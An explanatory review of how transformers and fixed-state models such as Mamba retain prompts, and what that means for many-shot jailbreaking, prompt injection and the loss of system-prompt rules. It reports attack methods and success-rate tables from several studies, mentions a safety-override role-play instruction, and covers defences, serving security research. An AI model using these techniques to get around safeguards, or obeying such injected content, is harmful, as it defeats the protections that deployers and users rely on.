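# Many-shot jailbreaking, prompt injection and system-prompt retention in fixed-state recurrent models and attention models

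## How attention models and fixed-state models remember a prompt

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any accompanying documents or examples. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which keep a separate record for every piece of the prompt. A smaller family, whose best-known members are Mamba and RWKV, compresses the prompt into a memory of constant size and updates that memory with each new piece. These models need less computation than transformers to process long texts, but they are worse at retrieving details from them.

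The difference matters for security because some attacks work entirely through the prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. A model with a poor memory for its prompt might be harder to attack this way, but it might also lose the operator's safety instructions at the top.

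An attention model is a standard transformer, which can access any earlier part of the prompt. A fixed-state model stores what it retains from the text in a block of numbers, called the state, whose size never changes. A hybrid model combines layers of both kinds.

### The key-value cache

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

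In an attention model, every attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer stores the key and value in the key-value cache, where they stay. To process the current token, it compares that token's query with all the keys in the cache and converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then outputs the weighted average of the stored values. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) writes this as o_i = V_i · softmax(K_i · q_i), where K_i and V_i hold the keys and values of all tokens up to the i-th, q_i is the current query, and softmax is the function that converts the match scores into weights.

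Each new token adds one entry per layer to the cache and leaves the older entries unchanged. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". The entries for a rule in the first line of a prompt are therefore the same after 50,000 more tokens. The rule's influence can still shrink, because the attention weights add up to one and are shared with every later token. The cache also grows with the text, and the model has to read it all again for every token it generates.

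### The recurrence

A fixed-state model has no such store. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, write the update that each Mamba layer performs, once per token, as

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input for token t, and h_(t-1) is the state before that token arrives (all zeros at the start of the text). A_t sets how much of the old state survives, and B_t sets how the new token enters the state. The result, h_t, replaces h_(t-1), and the layer keeps no copy of the old state. The layer then uses C_t to compute the output y_t from h_t, and y_t goes on towards the next layer.

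The product of the survival factors A_(j+1) to A_t determines how much of token j's contribution to the state remains at token t. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) sets out that in Mamba-2, A_t is a single decay factor between 0 and 1 for each part of the state. Small differences in this factor determine whether the opening of a long prompt survives. If the factor were 0.99 at every step, 37 per cent of a token's contribution would remain after 100 tokens, and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000. If it were 0.999, 37 per cent would remain after 1,000 tokens.

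In earlier state space models, the class to which Mamba belongs, A and B were the same for every token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the token at hand. The layer computes a step size, Δ_t, from the current token, and A_t and B_t both follow from it; B_t and C_t also draw on the token directly. A large step size wipes much of the old state and writes the new token strongly. A small one leaves the state almost untouched and lets the token pass by. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case the whole update reduces to a gate:

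h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from x_t. A filler word with g_t = 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the state in place. A token with g_t = 0.9 leaves 10 per cent.

Gu and Dao call this selection. They trained small models to memorise 16 tokens scattered at random among filler in a 4,096-token sequence. Accuracy was 18.3 per cent for a model with the older, fixed update and 97.0 per cent for the same design with selection.

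Selection also changes when a model filters information. *Mamba Explained*, an introductory essay in The Gradient, says that a transformer determines what is relevant when it looks something up, while Mamba discards information when it writes to its state. A fixed-state model that reads an operator's instructions at the top of a prompt must store them before it reads the question they will apply to. An unrelated token may later weaken the stored instructions.

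Linear attention and RWKV fit the same scheme. Linear attention uses keys, values and queries as a transformer does, but adds every key-value pair into one running matrix instead of storing the pairs separately. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) writes Mamba-2 in this form, S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^⊤ with output S_t q_t, so plain linear attention is the case with no decay (α_t = 1). The 2023 version of RWKV that Gu and Dao discuss works like the ratio of two such recurrences, with decay rates that do not depend on the token. Gated DeltaNet, a newer variant, first reads what the state already returns for a key and then writes only a correction. All of these models keep old and new material together in a memory of fixed size.

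### How large the two memories are

The published models Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b allow a fair comparison because they have nearly the same number of parameters and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, with the same tokenizer and for the same number of tokens.

Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers and a width of 2,560, according to PyPI's *mamba ssm*, the page of the official software package. Each layer doubles the width internally to 5,120 channels, and each channel carries 16 numbers of state; a configuration file for a model of this size on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists the same dimensions. The state therefore holds

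64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 values,

whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

For the cache, *Griffin* (2024) gives a general formula: two (for key and value) times the number of layers, the number of tokens, the number of key-value heads and the size of each head. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list 32 layers and a width of 2,560 for Pythia-2.8b, and in this model heads times head size equals the width. Each token thus adds

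2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 values.

Dividing one by the other gives exactly 32. After 32 tokens, roughly two short sentences, the two memories are the same size, and from the 33rd token on Pythia's is larger. At 2,048 tokens, the length on which both models trained, the cache holds about 336 million values, 64 times Mamba's state. (Mamba also keeps a small buffer of its most recent inputs for a short convolution four tokens wide. Counting that buffer moves the crossover to about 40 tokens at most.)

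The number 32 is specific to this pair of models, and newer designs of both kinds have changed the comparison. In many attention models, several query heads now share one set of keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* reports that Llama-3-70B stores 0.33 MB per token. Pythia-2.8b needs the same amount at two bytes a value, although Llama is about 25 times the size.

Fixed states have grown. Mamba-2 typically stores 64 or 128 numbers per channel, compared with Mamba's 16, which would put the crossover at 128 or 256 tokens for the dimensions above. In Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid model from NVIDIA, Liou and colleagues find that the state of a single fixed-state layer takes up as much memory as one attention layer's cache for 8,000 tokens. This is partly because the state uses four bytes per value and the cache uses one, so the state holds about as many values as the cache for 2,000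 tokens. On short prompts, a fixed state can therefore easily be larger than an attention cache, as *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) points out for linear attention in general.

These counts limit what a model could store, but they don't measure what it can retrieve. A model may never learn to use the capacity it has, so Jelassi and colleagues tested copying and lookup directly.

### What sits in the prompt and what sits in the weights

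Recall and in-context learning both depend on this memory. Recall is retrieving a specific item from earlier in the prompt, such as a phone number or the exact wording of a rule. In-context learning is picking up a task or a pattern of behaviour from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model might see five English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then translate a sixth. The two abilities overlap, but a model can follow the general pattern of fifty examples without being able to reproduce any one of them.

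The prompt of a deployed assistant usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions, followed by the user's text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse or its deployer told it not to do. The attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is often someone else, who places text in a web page, an e-mail or a paper so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or the deployer's. Le Mercier and colleagues divide a typical injection into a trigger, which draws the model away from its earlier instructions, and a payload, which contains the new instruction.

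Some of a model's safety behaviour does not depend on its memory of the prompt. Jelassi and colleagues distinguish memory that is independent of the input (the parameters, or weights) from memory that depends on it (the cache or the state). Training sets the weights, which do not change while the model reads. When a developer trains a model to decline requests for help with making a weapon, the tendency to decline is stored in the weights. It is therefore the same at token 100,000 as at token 1, and neither a fixed-state model nor an attention model can lose it during a prompt. A trained refusal can still fail because the text in the prompt may outweigh it, and most jailbreaks are designed to make this happen.

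An instruction that exists only in the prompt is not stored in the model's weights. Suppose a bank deploys an assistant whose system prompt says it must never discuss one customer's account with another. Training may have taught the model to protect privacy in general, but not this particular rule. An attention model holds the rule in its cache, while a fixed-state model holds it in the state along with everything else it has read since. If later updates erase the rule from that state, the model has no other copy.

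The distinction also limits what some experiments can show. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b are base models, trained only on raw text and not to follow instructions or refuse requests. They are a good pair for testing whether information survives in memory, but of little use for testing whether a trained refusal withstands attack.

### Three expectations

These mechanisms support arguments for three different outcomes. The first two are compatible, and together they would trade one risk for another.

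Weak in-context learning might protect a model from many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on a hundred compliant exchanges pushing the model further than ten. An attention model keeps all hundred in its cache, but a fixed-state model has to compress them into the same few million values, where the early ones fade or blur into the later ones. If this weakens the accumulated pattern, the examples should push the model less towards compliance, while its trained tendency to refuse stays just as strong.

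But weak recall might also expose a fixed-state model to attack. The system prompt comes first, so the model's memory of it goes through more updates than its memory of any later text. An attacker's instruction in a document near the end goes through very few. By the time the model answers, its memory of the deployer's rule may have decayed while the attacker's text is largely intact, and the model cannot reread the rule. Le Mercier and colleagues study attacks based on this limitation.

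The choice of memory may also hardly matter once other differences are controlled for. How readily a model refuses depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do. If a fixed-state model and an attention model come from developers who used different data and safety training, a gap in attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted) cannot simply be attributed to the state. Many models in current use also combine fixed-state layers with attention layers. Liou and colleagues list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 and Kimi-K3 among the production models built this way, and *Minima-KV* (2026) describes every fourth layer of Qwen3.6-27B as a full attention layer with its own cache. If a rule has faded from the state, the model may still be able to retrieve it through the attention layers.

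## Many-shot jailbreaking of attention models

Weak in-context learning can protect a model only from attacks that depend on in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking appears to be one of them, since it works through examples in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) introduced the attack with experiments on five attention models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. A year later, another group found that some models also became less safe when the prompt was filled with harmless or meaningless text, so the length of a prompt might make a model less safe regardless of what the model learns from it.

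### The original experiments

The attacker's real question comes at the end of the prompt, after the invented exchanges. Other researchers had tried this with a handful of exchanges, or "shots". Context windows then grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023, which made room for hundreds of shots.

Anil and colleagues measured three kinds of behaviour. They requested help with four categories of malicious use, asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and asked harmless questions to see whether the model would reply with insults. They had Claude 2.0 classify each answer to a malicious request as a refusal or a potentially harmful response. The classifier was right on 98 per cent of 2,000 hand-labelled answers.

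For malicious requests to Claude 2.0, the attack success rates were:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. The other behaviours took fewer examples to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held enough examples, generally around 128.

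Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the best earlier technique that HarmBench's developers had tried on the same model.

The examples did not have to match the final question if they covered enough other categories. When the team asked for deceptive content after only examples of discrimination, the attack failed. When they drew the examples from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception itself. The model seems to pick up a general habit of complying, which doesn't require retrieving any particular example, so poor recall alone would not stop the attack.

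### The power law

A success rate is a coarse measure. It reads zero both for a model that would comply once in a thousand attempts and for one that would never comply. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to a specific harmful answer. They report it as a negative log-likelihood, which is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it fell with the number of examples n as

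negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the value at one example, so a high C means that the model starts out resistant. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples reduce that resistance. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness. K is the lower limit that the curve approaches as the attacker adds examples.

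If C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (illustrative numbers, not values from the paper), the negative log-likelihood with 1 example is 4, so the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−4), about 2 per cent. With 16 examples, the negative log-likelihood falls to 4/√16 = 1 and the probability rises to 37 per cent. With 256 examples, the negative log-likelihood is 4/√256 = 0.25 and the probability is 78 per cent.

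The effect of a defence depends on which parameter it changes. With the other parameters fixed, doubling C to 8 means the attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 37 per cent. If α halves to 0.25, the attacker needs 256. If α drops to zero, the probability stays at 2 per cent for a prompt of any length. A floor of K = 0.5 would cap the probability at 61 per cent. Raising C increases the number of examples needed, but an attacker can still supply them if the context window is long enough.

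The team found the same kind of curve when it tested the base model underlying Claude 2.0 on six ordinary datasets of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and in-context learning share a mechanism, and Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

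The paper supports it with a simplified model in which a single attention head averages a summary of each example, and the answer depends on the examples only through that average. As the number of examples n grows, the average settles and the expected success rate approaches its limit, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The team did not test whether real models work this way. If they do, a defence that flattens the curve for harmful examples may also damage ordinary learning from examples, and a fixed-state model that learns more slowly from examples should have a smaller α and be harder to jailbreak.

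Results across model sizes give some further support to the shared mechanism. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples and had larger exponents, which is expected if better in-context learners are easier to attack. But the pattern does not hold on every task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, one exponent fitted all sizes on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and size changed only a separate term added to the curve.

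### Whether safety training changes the slope

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during standard safety training, both supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. Both raised the starting point, C, without reducing α. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt held no examples, but each further example increased their compliance as effectively as before.

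The team then fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to attacks with up to 10 examples and tested it on attacks with up to 30. C went up again, and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model had the same result. Anthropic's summary says such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery was also an author of the original paper. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 examples and ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary chats and number-sequence puzzles. They also tried input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has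 to imitate them in ordinary text.

They tested the results on three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults, with up to 48 examples. A negative slope in their fits means that more examples make the harmful answer more likely, and a slope of zero means that they have no effect. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with cleaning alone and 0.005 with cleaning and fine-tuning together. On the set of harmful questions where the attack was hardest to stop, it went from −0.022 to −0.013, so more examples still strengthened the attack there. Two language models judged the actual answers. According to their judgements, the untuned model was highly vulnerable at 48 examples, cleaning alone eliminated the jailbreaks on three of the four sets, and fine-tuning essentially eliminated them on all four. The tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn ordinary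 tasks from examples, so the defence avoided the side effect that Anil and colleagues had feared.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in their training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery did not test beyond the lengths they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's flat slopes therefore show that a model can learn to resist attacks of a familiar length, but not whether it would resist longer ones. The findings on turn markers also agree on the insult task, where they overlap. Anil and colleagues saw no substantial change in slope when they changed the markers, and Ackerman and Panickssery found no significant change on insults, though they did find one on the harmful questions.

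Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that on the stubborn set the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the original version of the same model on 128,000-token prompts, so an attacker could fit a prompt four times the estimated length.

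### Whether length alone does the damage

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filter off. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, a block of filler and one of 50 clearly harmful questions. The filler types included harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, single exchanges repeated hundreds of times, published essays and meaningless placeholder text. GPT-4o judged the answers, and they ran each condition five times.

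One comparison varied the number of harmful examples while keeping the total length at about 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88 per cent of the questions after 128 long examples, 85 per cent after 512 medium ones and 80 per cent after 2,048 short ones. Using sixteen times as many examples did not strengthen the attack, which suggests that their number was not what mattered.

The results for different kinds of filler are less uniform than the paper's conclusion, that context length is the main factor. At about 128,000 tokens, the success rates were:

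| Filler | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (short prompt) | 3% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| 512 harmful exchanges | 85% | 0% | 87% | 4% |
| 512 harmless exchanges | 33% | 2% | 71% | 3% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 79% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Placeholder text as questions and answers | 76% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
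| Continuous placeholder text | 95% | 5% | 18% | 7% |
| Essays | 15% | 0% | 68% | 9% |

Length can weaken a model's refusals without any harmful examples, but how much depends on the model and the filler. The effect was clearest in Llama-3.1-70B, which complied with almost every request after even placeholder text, though essays of the same length affected it much less. Qwen2.5-7B was vulnerable to essays but largely resistant to repetition, and the remaining two models barely changed. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, repeating one harmless exchange 512 times cut the attack success rate from 13 to 3 per cent.

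The design also has a confound, because every prompt behind this table opened with a role-play instruction written to override the model's safety rules. Anil and colleagues had already found that adding a second jailbreak can make the many-shot attack work with fewer examples, so the filler may be amplifying the instruction. Kim and colleagues tested a neutral instruction only with the harmful exchanges. With it, Llama-3.1-70B went from 4 per cent at 256 examples to 78 per cent at 512, and Qwen2.5-7B from 10 to 92 per cent. The two smaller Llama models in the main tests stayed at zero. These results confirm that harmful examples work on some models without the role-play instruction, but they can't show whether harmless filler does.

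It is also unclear why success often peaked early, fell, and rose again near the end of the context window. With the role-play instruction in place, a single harmless exchange of roughly 250 tokens raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3 to 83 per cent, and a prompt that short does not test the effect of long contexts. The late rise may have occurred because models work badly near the end of their context window. The judge's instructions centred on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused answer that contained no refusal could have counted as a success.

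Results on Llama-3.1-8B also show a weakness in using the power law to measure danger. Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily on this model as they added examples, while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. This is possible because a harmful answer can become far more probable and still be less probable than a refusal.

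Training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Harmful examples made the base version of Llama-3.1-8B comply more and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. The instruction-tuned version was more resistant to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Such training could hide the effect of harmful examples while leaving the effect of length in place.

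Weak in-context learning should protect fixed-state models only if the examples cause the jailbreak. If the prompt's length causes it, a fixed-state model still has to process 128,000 tokens before the harmful question, and learning poorly from examples would not obviously help. In-context learning remains the better explanation for the smooth rise that Anil and colleagues measured, but models that fail after pages of placeholder text must be failing for another reason.

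### Defences in the prompt, and newer models

Some defences change the prompt rather than the model. Anil and colleagues tested two of these on deceptive requests, using an attack with 205 examples that succeeded 61 per cent of the time without a defence. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack reduced the success rate only to 54 per cent, while placing a written warning both before and after the attack reduced it to 2 per cent. The team did not measure how often the warnings would make a model refuse harmless requests.

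A safety reminder may work better near the end of the prompt than at the start. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end, and reports substantially lower attack success rates on both open and closed models. It proposes that many harmful examples act like a round of fine-tuning, shifting the model's internal representations away from the region where it refuses, and that the final example pushes them back. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested a safety system prompt against four jailbreaks other than many-shot, with increasing amounts of padding. The system prompt was competitive with other defences at short lengths, but at long ones the model did worse with it than without it. Defences that acted on the model's internal activations at every token remained effective. None of these experiments moved the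 same text from the start of the prompt to the end, so the role of position is still an inference.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added mitigations to its own systems. The success rates in this section come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones, which may have training or filters against this attack. Long contexts were still a problem for at least one stronger model, however. In initial experiments reported in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request was placed inside a long record of earlier work.

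## Copying and lookup in fixed-state models

The idea that fixed-state models resist many-shot attacks and the worry that they lose system prompts both assume that these models recall prompts poorly. Jelassi and colleagues supported this assumption in 2024 by proving that a fixed-state model must fail to copy a text once it is long enough. In their experiments, trained fixed-state models failed on texts thousands of times shorter than the proof requires, and several later studies have looked for the reason.

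### The copying theorem

The theorem concerns a copying task. A model reads a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens, followed by a marker, and must then reproduce the string exactly. There are D^L possible strings, all equally likely.

Once the model has read the marker, everything it goes on to write depends only on its state at that moment. The state determines the first output token. The state and that token together determine the next state, which determines the second token, and so on. Two strings that leave the model in the same state therefore get the same answer, which can be right for only one of them. A state of b bits has at most 2^b values, so the model can copy at most 2^b different strings:

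share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^b / D^L

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values. A two-letter alphabet gives 1,024 strings of 10 letters, so a model with this state could in principle copy them all. There are 4,096 strings of 12 letters, so it could copy at most a quarter of them. At 20 letters, it could copy at most about one string in a thousand.

The limit holds for any update rule and any number of weights, because the proof depends only on the size of the state. But it applies to exact copies of random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store. A model that can't repeat a paragraph word for word may also still retain its meaning.

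An attention model avoids the limit because its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can copy by lookup. It finds where the last n tokens it has written occur in the original and outputs the token that follows them there. The copying fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. With L = 1,000, D = 50,000 and n = 3, that is less than one in a hundred million.

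For a real fixed-state model, the theorem's limit is very loose. The state of Mamba-2.8b holds 5,242,880 values. At 16 bits each, that makes

5,242,880 × 16 = 83,886,080 bits,

or about 84 million. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 5.4 million random tokens. That is more than 2,600 times the 2,048-token length on which the model trained. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect failure on a prompt of ordinary length.

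### What trained models could copy in 2024

Jelassi and colleagues first trained transformers and Mamba models from scratch, each with about 160 million parameters. The transformers needed one hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and one tenth as many for strings of up to 30 letters.

After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, all the models could copy strings of that length. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer, which used a position scheme the team designed for this kind of lookup, copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

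In another task, the models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it was trained on. When the sequence came first, Mamba generalised perfectly to longer strings, because it could ignore everything that didn't match.

The team then compared published Pythia and Mamba models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so it was not simply the weaker model, but it did worse on all three tests of recall:

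- **Copying.** The prompt contained two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third. The smallest Pythia model copied far better than the largest Mamba. When the team shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, both kinds of model got worse, and the largest Mamba scored zero on passages of 300 tokens.
- **Phone book.** The models read a list of invented names and numbers, and then had to give the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model again beat the largest Mamba.
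- **Questions about a paragraph.** The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs from SQuAD, a standard reading test. Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer, although this test used only 50 questions for each length.

The phone-book result is hard to explain by a lack of space in the state. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so 70 of them take about 2,300 bits, plus some more for the names. Mamba-2.8b's state has 84 million bits.

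### Interference between stored items

The figure of 84 million bits is based on the assumption that a model can use every bit of its state independently. Fixed-state models store information much less efficiently because they add new items on top of old ones.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how small Mamba models perform associative recall, a task in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs and must give the matching value when a key appears again. Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, first joins each value to its key. The layer then adds the pair to the state as a product of two vectors. When a key reappears, multiplying the state by that key returns the matching value, plus a small error from every other stored pair. These errors arise because the keys are compressed into too few numbers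 to be completely distinct.

On average the errors partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number of pairs. From this, Koren and colleagues derive that the state must grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also prove that no model can use a smaller state, except by a constant factor.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured that factor for linear attention in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half keys and half values, a state of S numbers could hold about S/32 key-value pairs. A value drawn from 4,096 possibilities takes 12 bits, so the models stored about 0.4 bits per number, compared with the 16 assumed above. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the capacity was about S/36 pairs.

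If that ratio also held for Mamba-2.8b, each of its 64 layers, with 81,920 numbers of state, could store about 2,300 pairs. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a different design. But even if every digit in the phone book took up its own pair, 70 entries would need only 700 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained a single layer directly on the task. It had the same state size as a layer in their language models and retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token text. Interference therefore reduces capacity a great deal, but probably not enough to explain failure on a short phone book.

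### Training and the interference wall

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested several fixed-state designs with the same amount of memory. In one experiment, the models read four pairs, then distracting tokens, then a question about one of the pairs. Versions of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all performed at chance (1.9 per cent). Their 45 runs all scored between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, whether the sequence had 64, 128 or 256 tokens. An attention model scored 100 per cent in all 15 of its runs.

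Boesch and Wee call this an interference wall. They think the models never learned which tokens to store, because training scored only one token at the end of each sequence. A full state doesn't seem to explain the result, because accuracy should then fall gradually as the number of pairs grows, and the same kind of model could store 32 pairs when there were no distractors. Fading doesn't seem to explain it either, because accuracy should then fall with distance, but it was already at chance on the shortest sequences.

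To test this, they kept the model the same and varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, starting from zero. This raised the model's score from 2.1 per cent to 100 per cent. Success still depended on the random starting point. With varied distances, 7 of 10 runs scored above 80 per cent, compared with 1 of 10 without them, even though the runs without them had more scored answers per sequence. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing it only while accuracy stayed high worked in all six.

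These results are preliminary, come from very small models, and have not been peer reviewed. Boesch and Wee also summarise their follow-up on models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they converted from attention models. A similar training schedule worked in most runs, but the converted models performed at chance on tokens outside the range used in training. They had learned to look up familiar symbols but had not learned general recall.

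### The convolution and the gates

Mamba's architecture, as well as its training, may cause failures. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces one failure to the convolution. Chen and colleagues trained small models to match a sequence of three numbers with the same sequence in reverse. Mamba learned its training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, while a transformer solved the task. The convolution gives each position a different weight, so a sequence and its reverse are quite different by the time they reach the state. When Chen and colleagues let the input bypass the convolution and added information about position, Mamba solved the task too.

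The convolution appears to help with ordinary recall. Boesch and Wee found that, with 32 pairs and a state of 1,024 numbers, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 52 to 98 per cent in Gated DeltaNet and from 15 to 59 per cent in a version of Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet reached 87 per cent without a convolution at a better learning rate, so part of its gain came from the training settings. Phone-book lookup doesn't involve reversing anything, so the weakness Chen and colleagues found is unlikely to be the main cause of failure there.

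In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested phone-book lookup in two much larger models, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral-Mamba. They put the question before the phone book, where a system prompt would be, so the model only had to remember one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew, and they cite earlier work in which transformers did much better with the question first. Small models in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments had handled this arrangement perfectly, but they had been trained only on that task.

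Adding the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues used the marker to find where the model failed without it. Each layer sets the step size from its own representation of the token, so it can favour the correct entry only if earlier layers have already added the information that this is the requested entry. That information was detectable after one or two layers with the marker, but without it the signal took nearly ten layers to reach full strength and several more to appear in the step sizes. The layers that mattered most for storing the number were in the early to middle part of the network, often before the step sizes had adjusted.

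Yarden and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing the step sizes for the ten digits of the number. Copying them from the marked version to the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and copying them the other way lowered it. Directly increasing the step sizes for those digits made accuracy nearly perfect. These results show that the state had room for the number and that the model could read it out. They leave open whether better training would fix the timing or whether the step size needs to depend on more than the current token.

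### A fixed state that succeeds where the transformer fails

One recent experiment reversed the usual result. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small DeltaNet, a relative of linear attention, with a 32 KiB state to remember 32 new pairs in each sequence. It chose the right value 99.95 per cent of the time, and accuracy stayed above 99.8 per cent when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. Erasing its first layer's state before the question removed the ability.

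A transformer of about the same size scored 2.8 per cent, slightly below the 3.1 per cent expected from guessing. Larson tried eleven configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters and three times as much training, and none learned the task.

This result cannot show that a fixed state recalls better than attention, or that it does so with less memory. The transformer had every pair in its cache, and attention models solved similar tasks in the experiments of Boesch and Wee and of Lindqvist and Orvieto. Something in the training or set-up must have stopped it from learning, and Larson did not find out what. One of Boesch and Wee's attention models similarly failed on the varied-distance task in every run until they changed how it represented position. To compare memory use, researchers would need to start with a transformer that can do the task and shrink its cache until it fails.

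The DeltaNet's success still shows that 32 KiB is enough for 32 pairs, but that is well within the capacity that Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio predicts. The model also mixed a fixed random pattern for each token into the keys, which probably made them easier to tell apart. The tables of these patterns take up another 24.5 MiB. The filler contained no new pairs, so the experiment did not test whether later information would overwrite earlier information, as it might in a real prompt.

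### The gap in newer models

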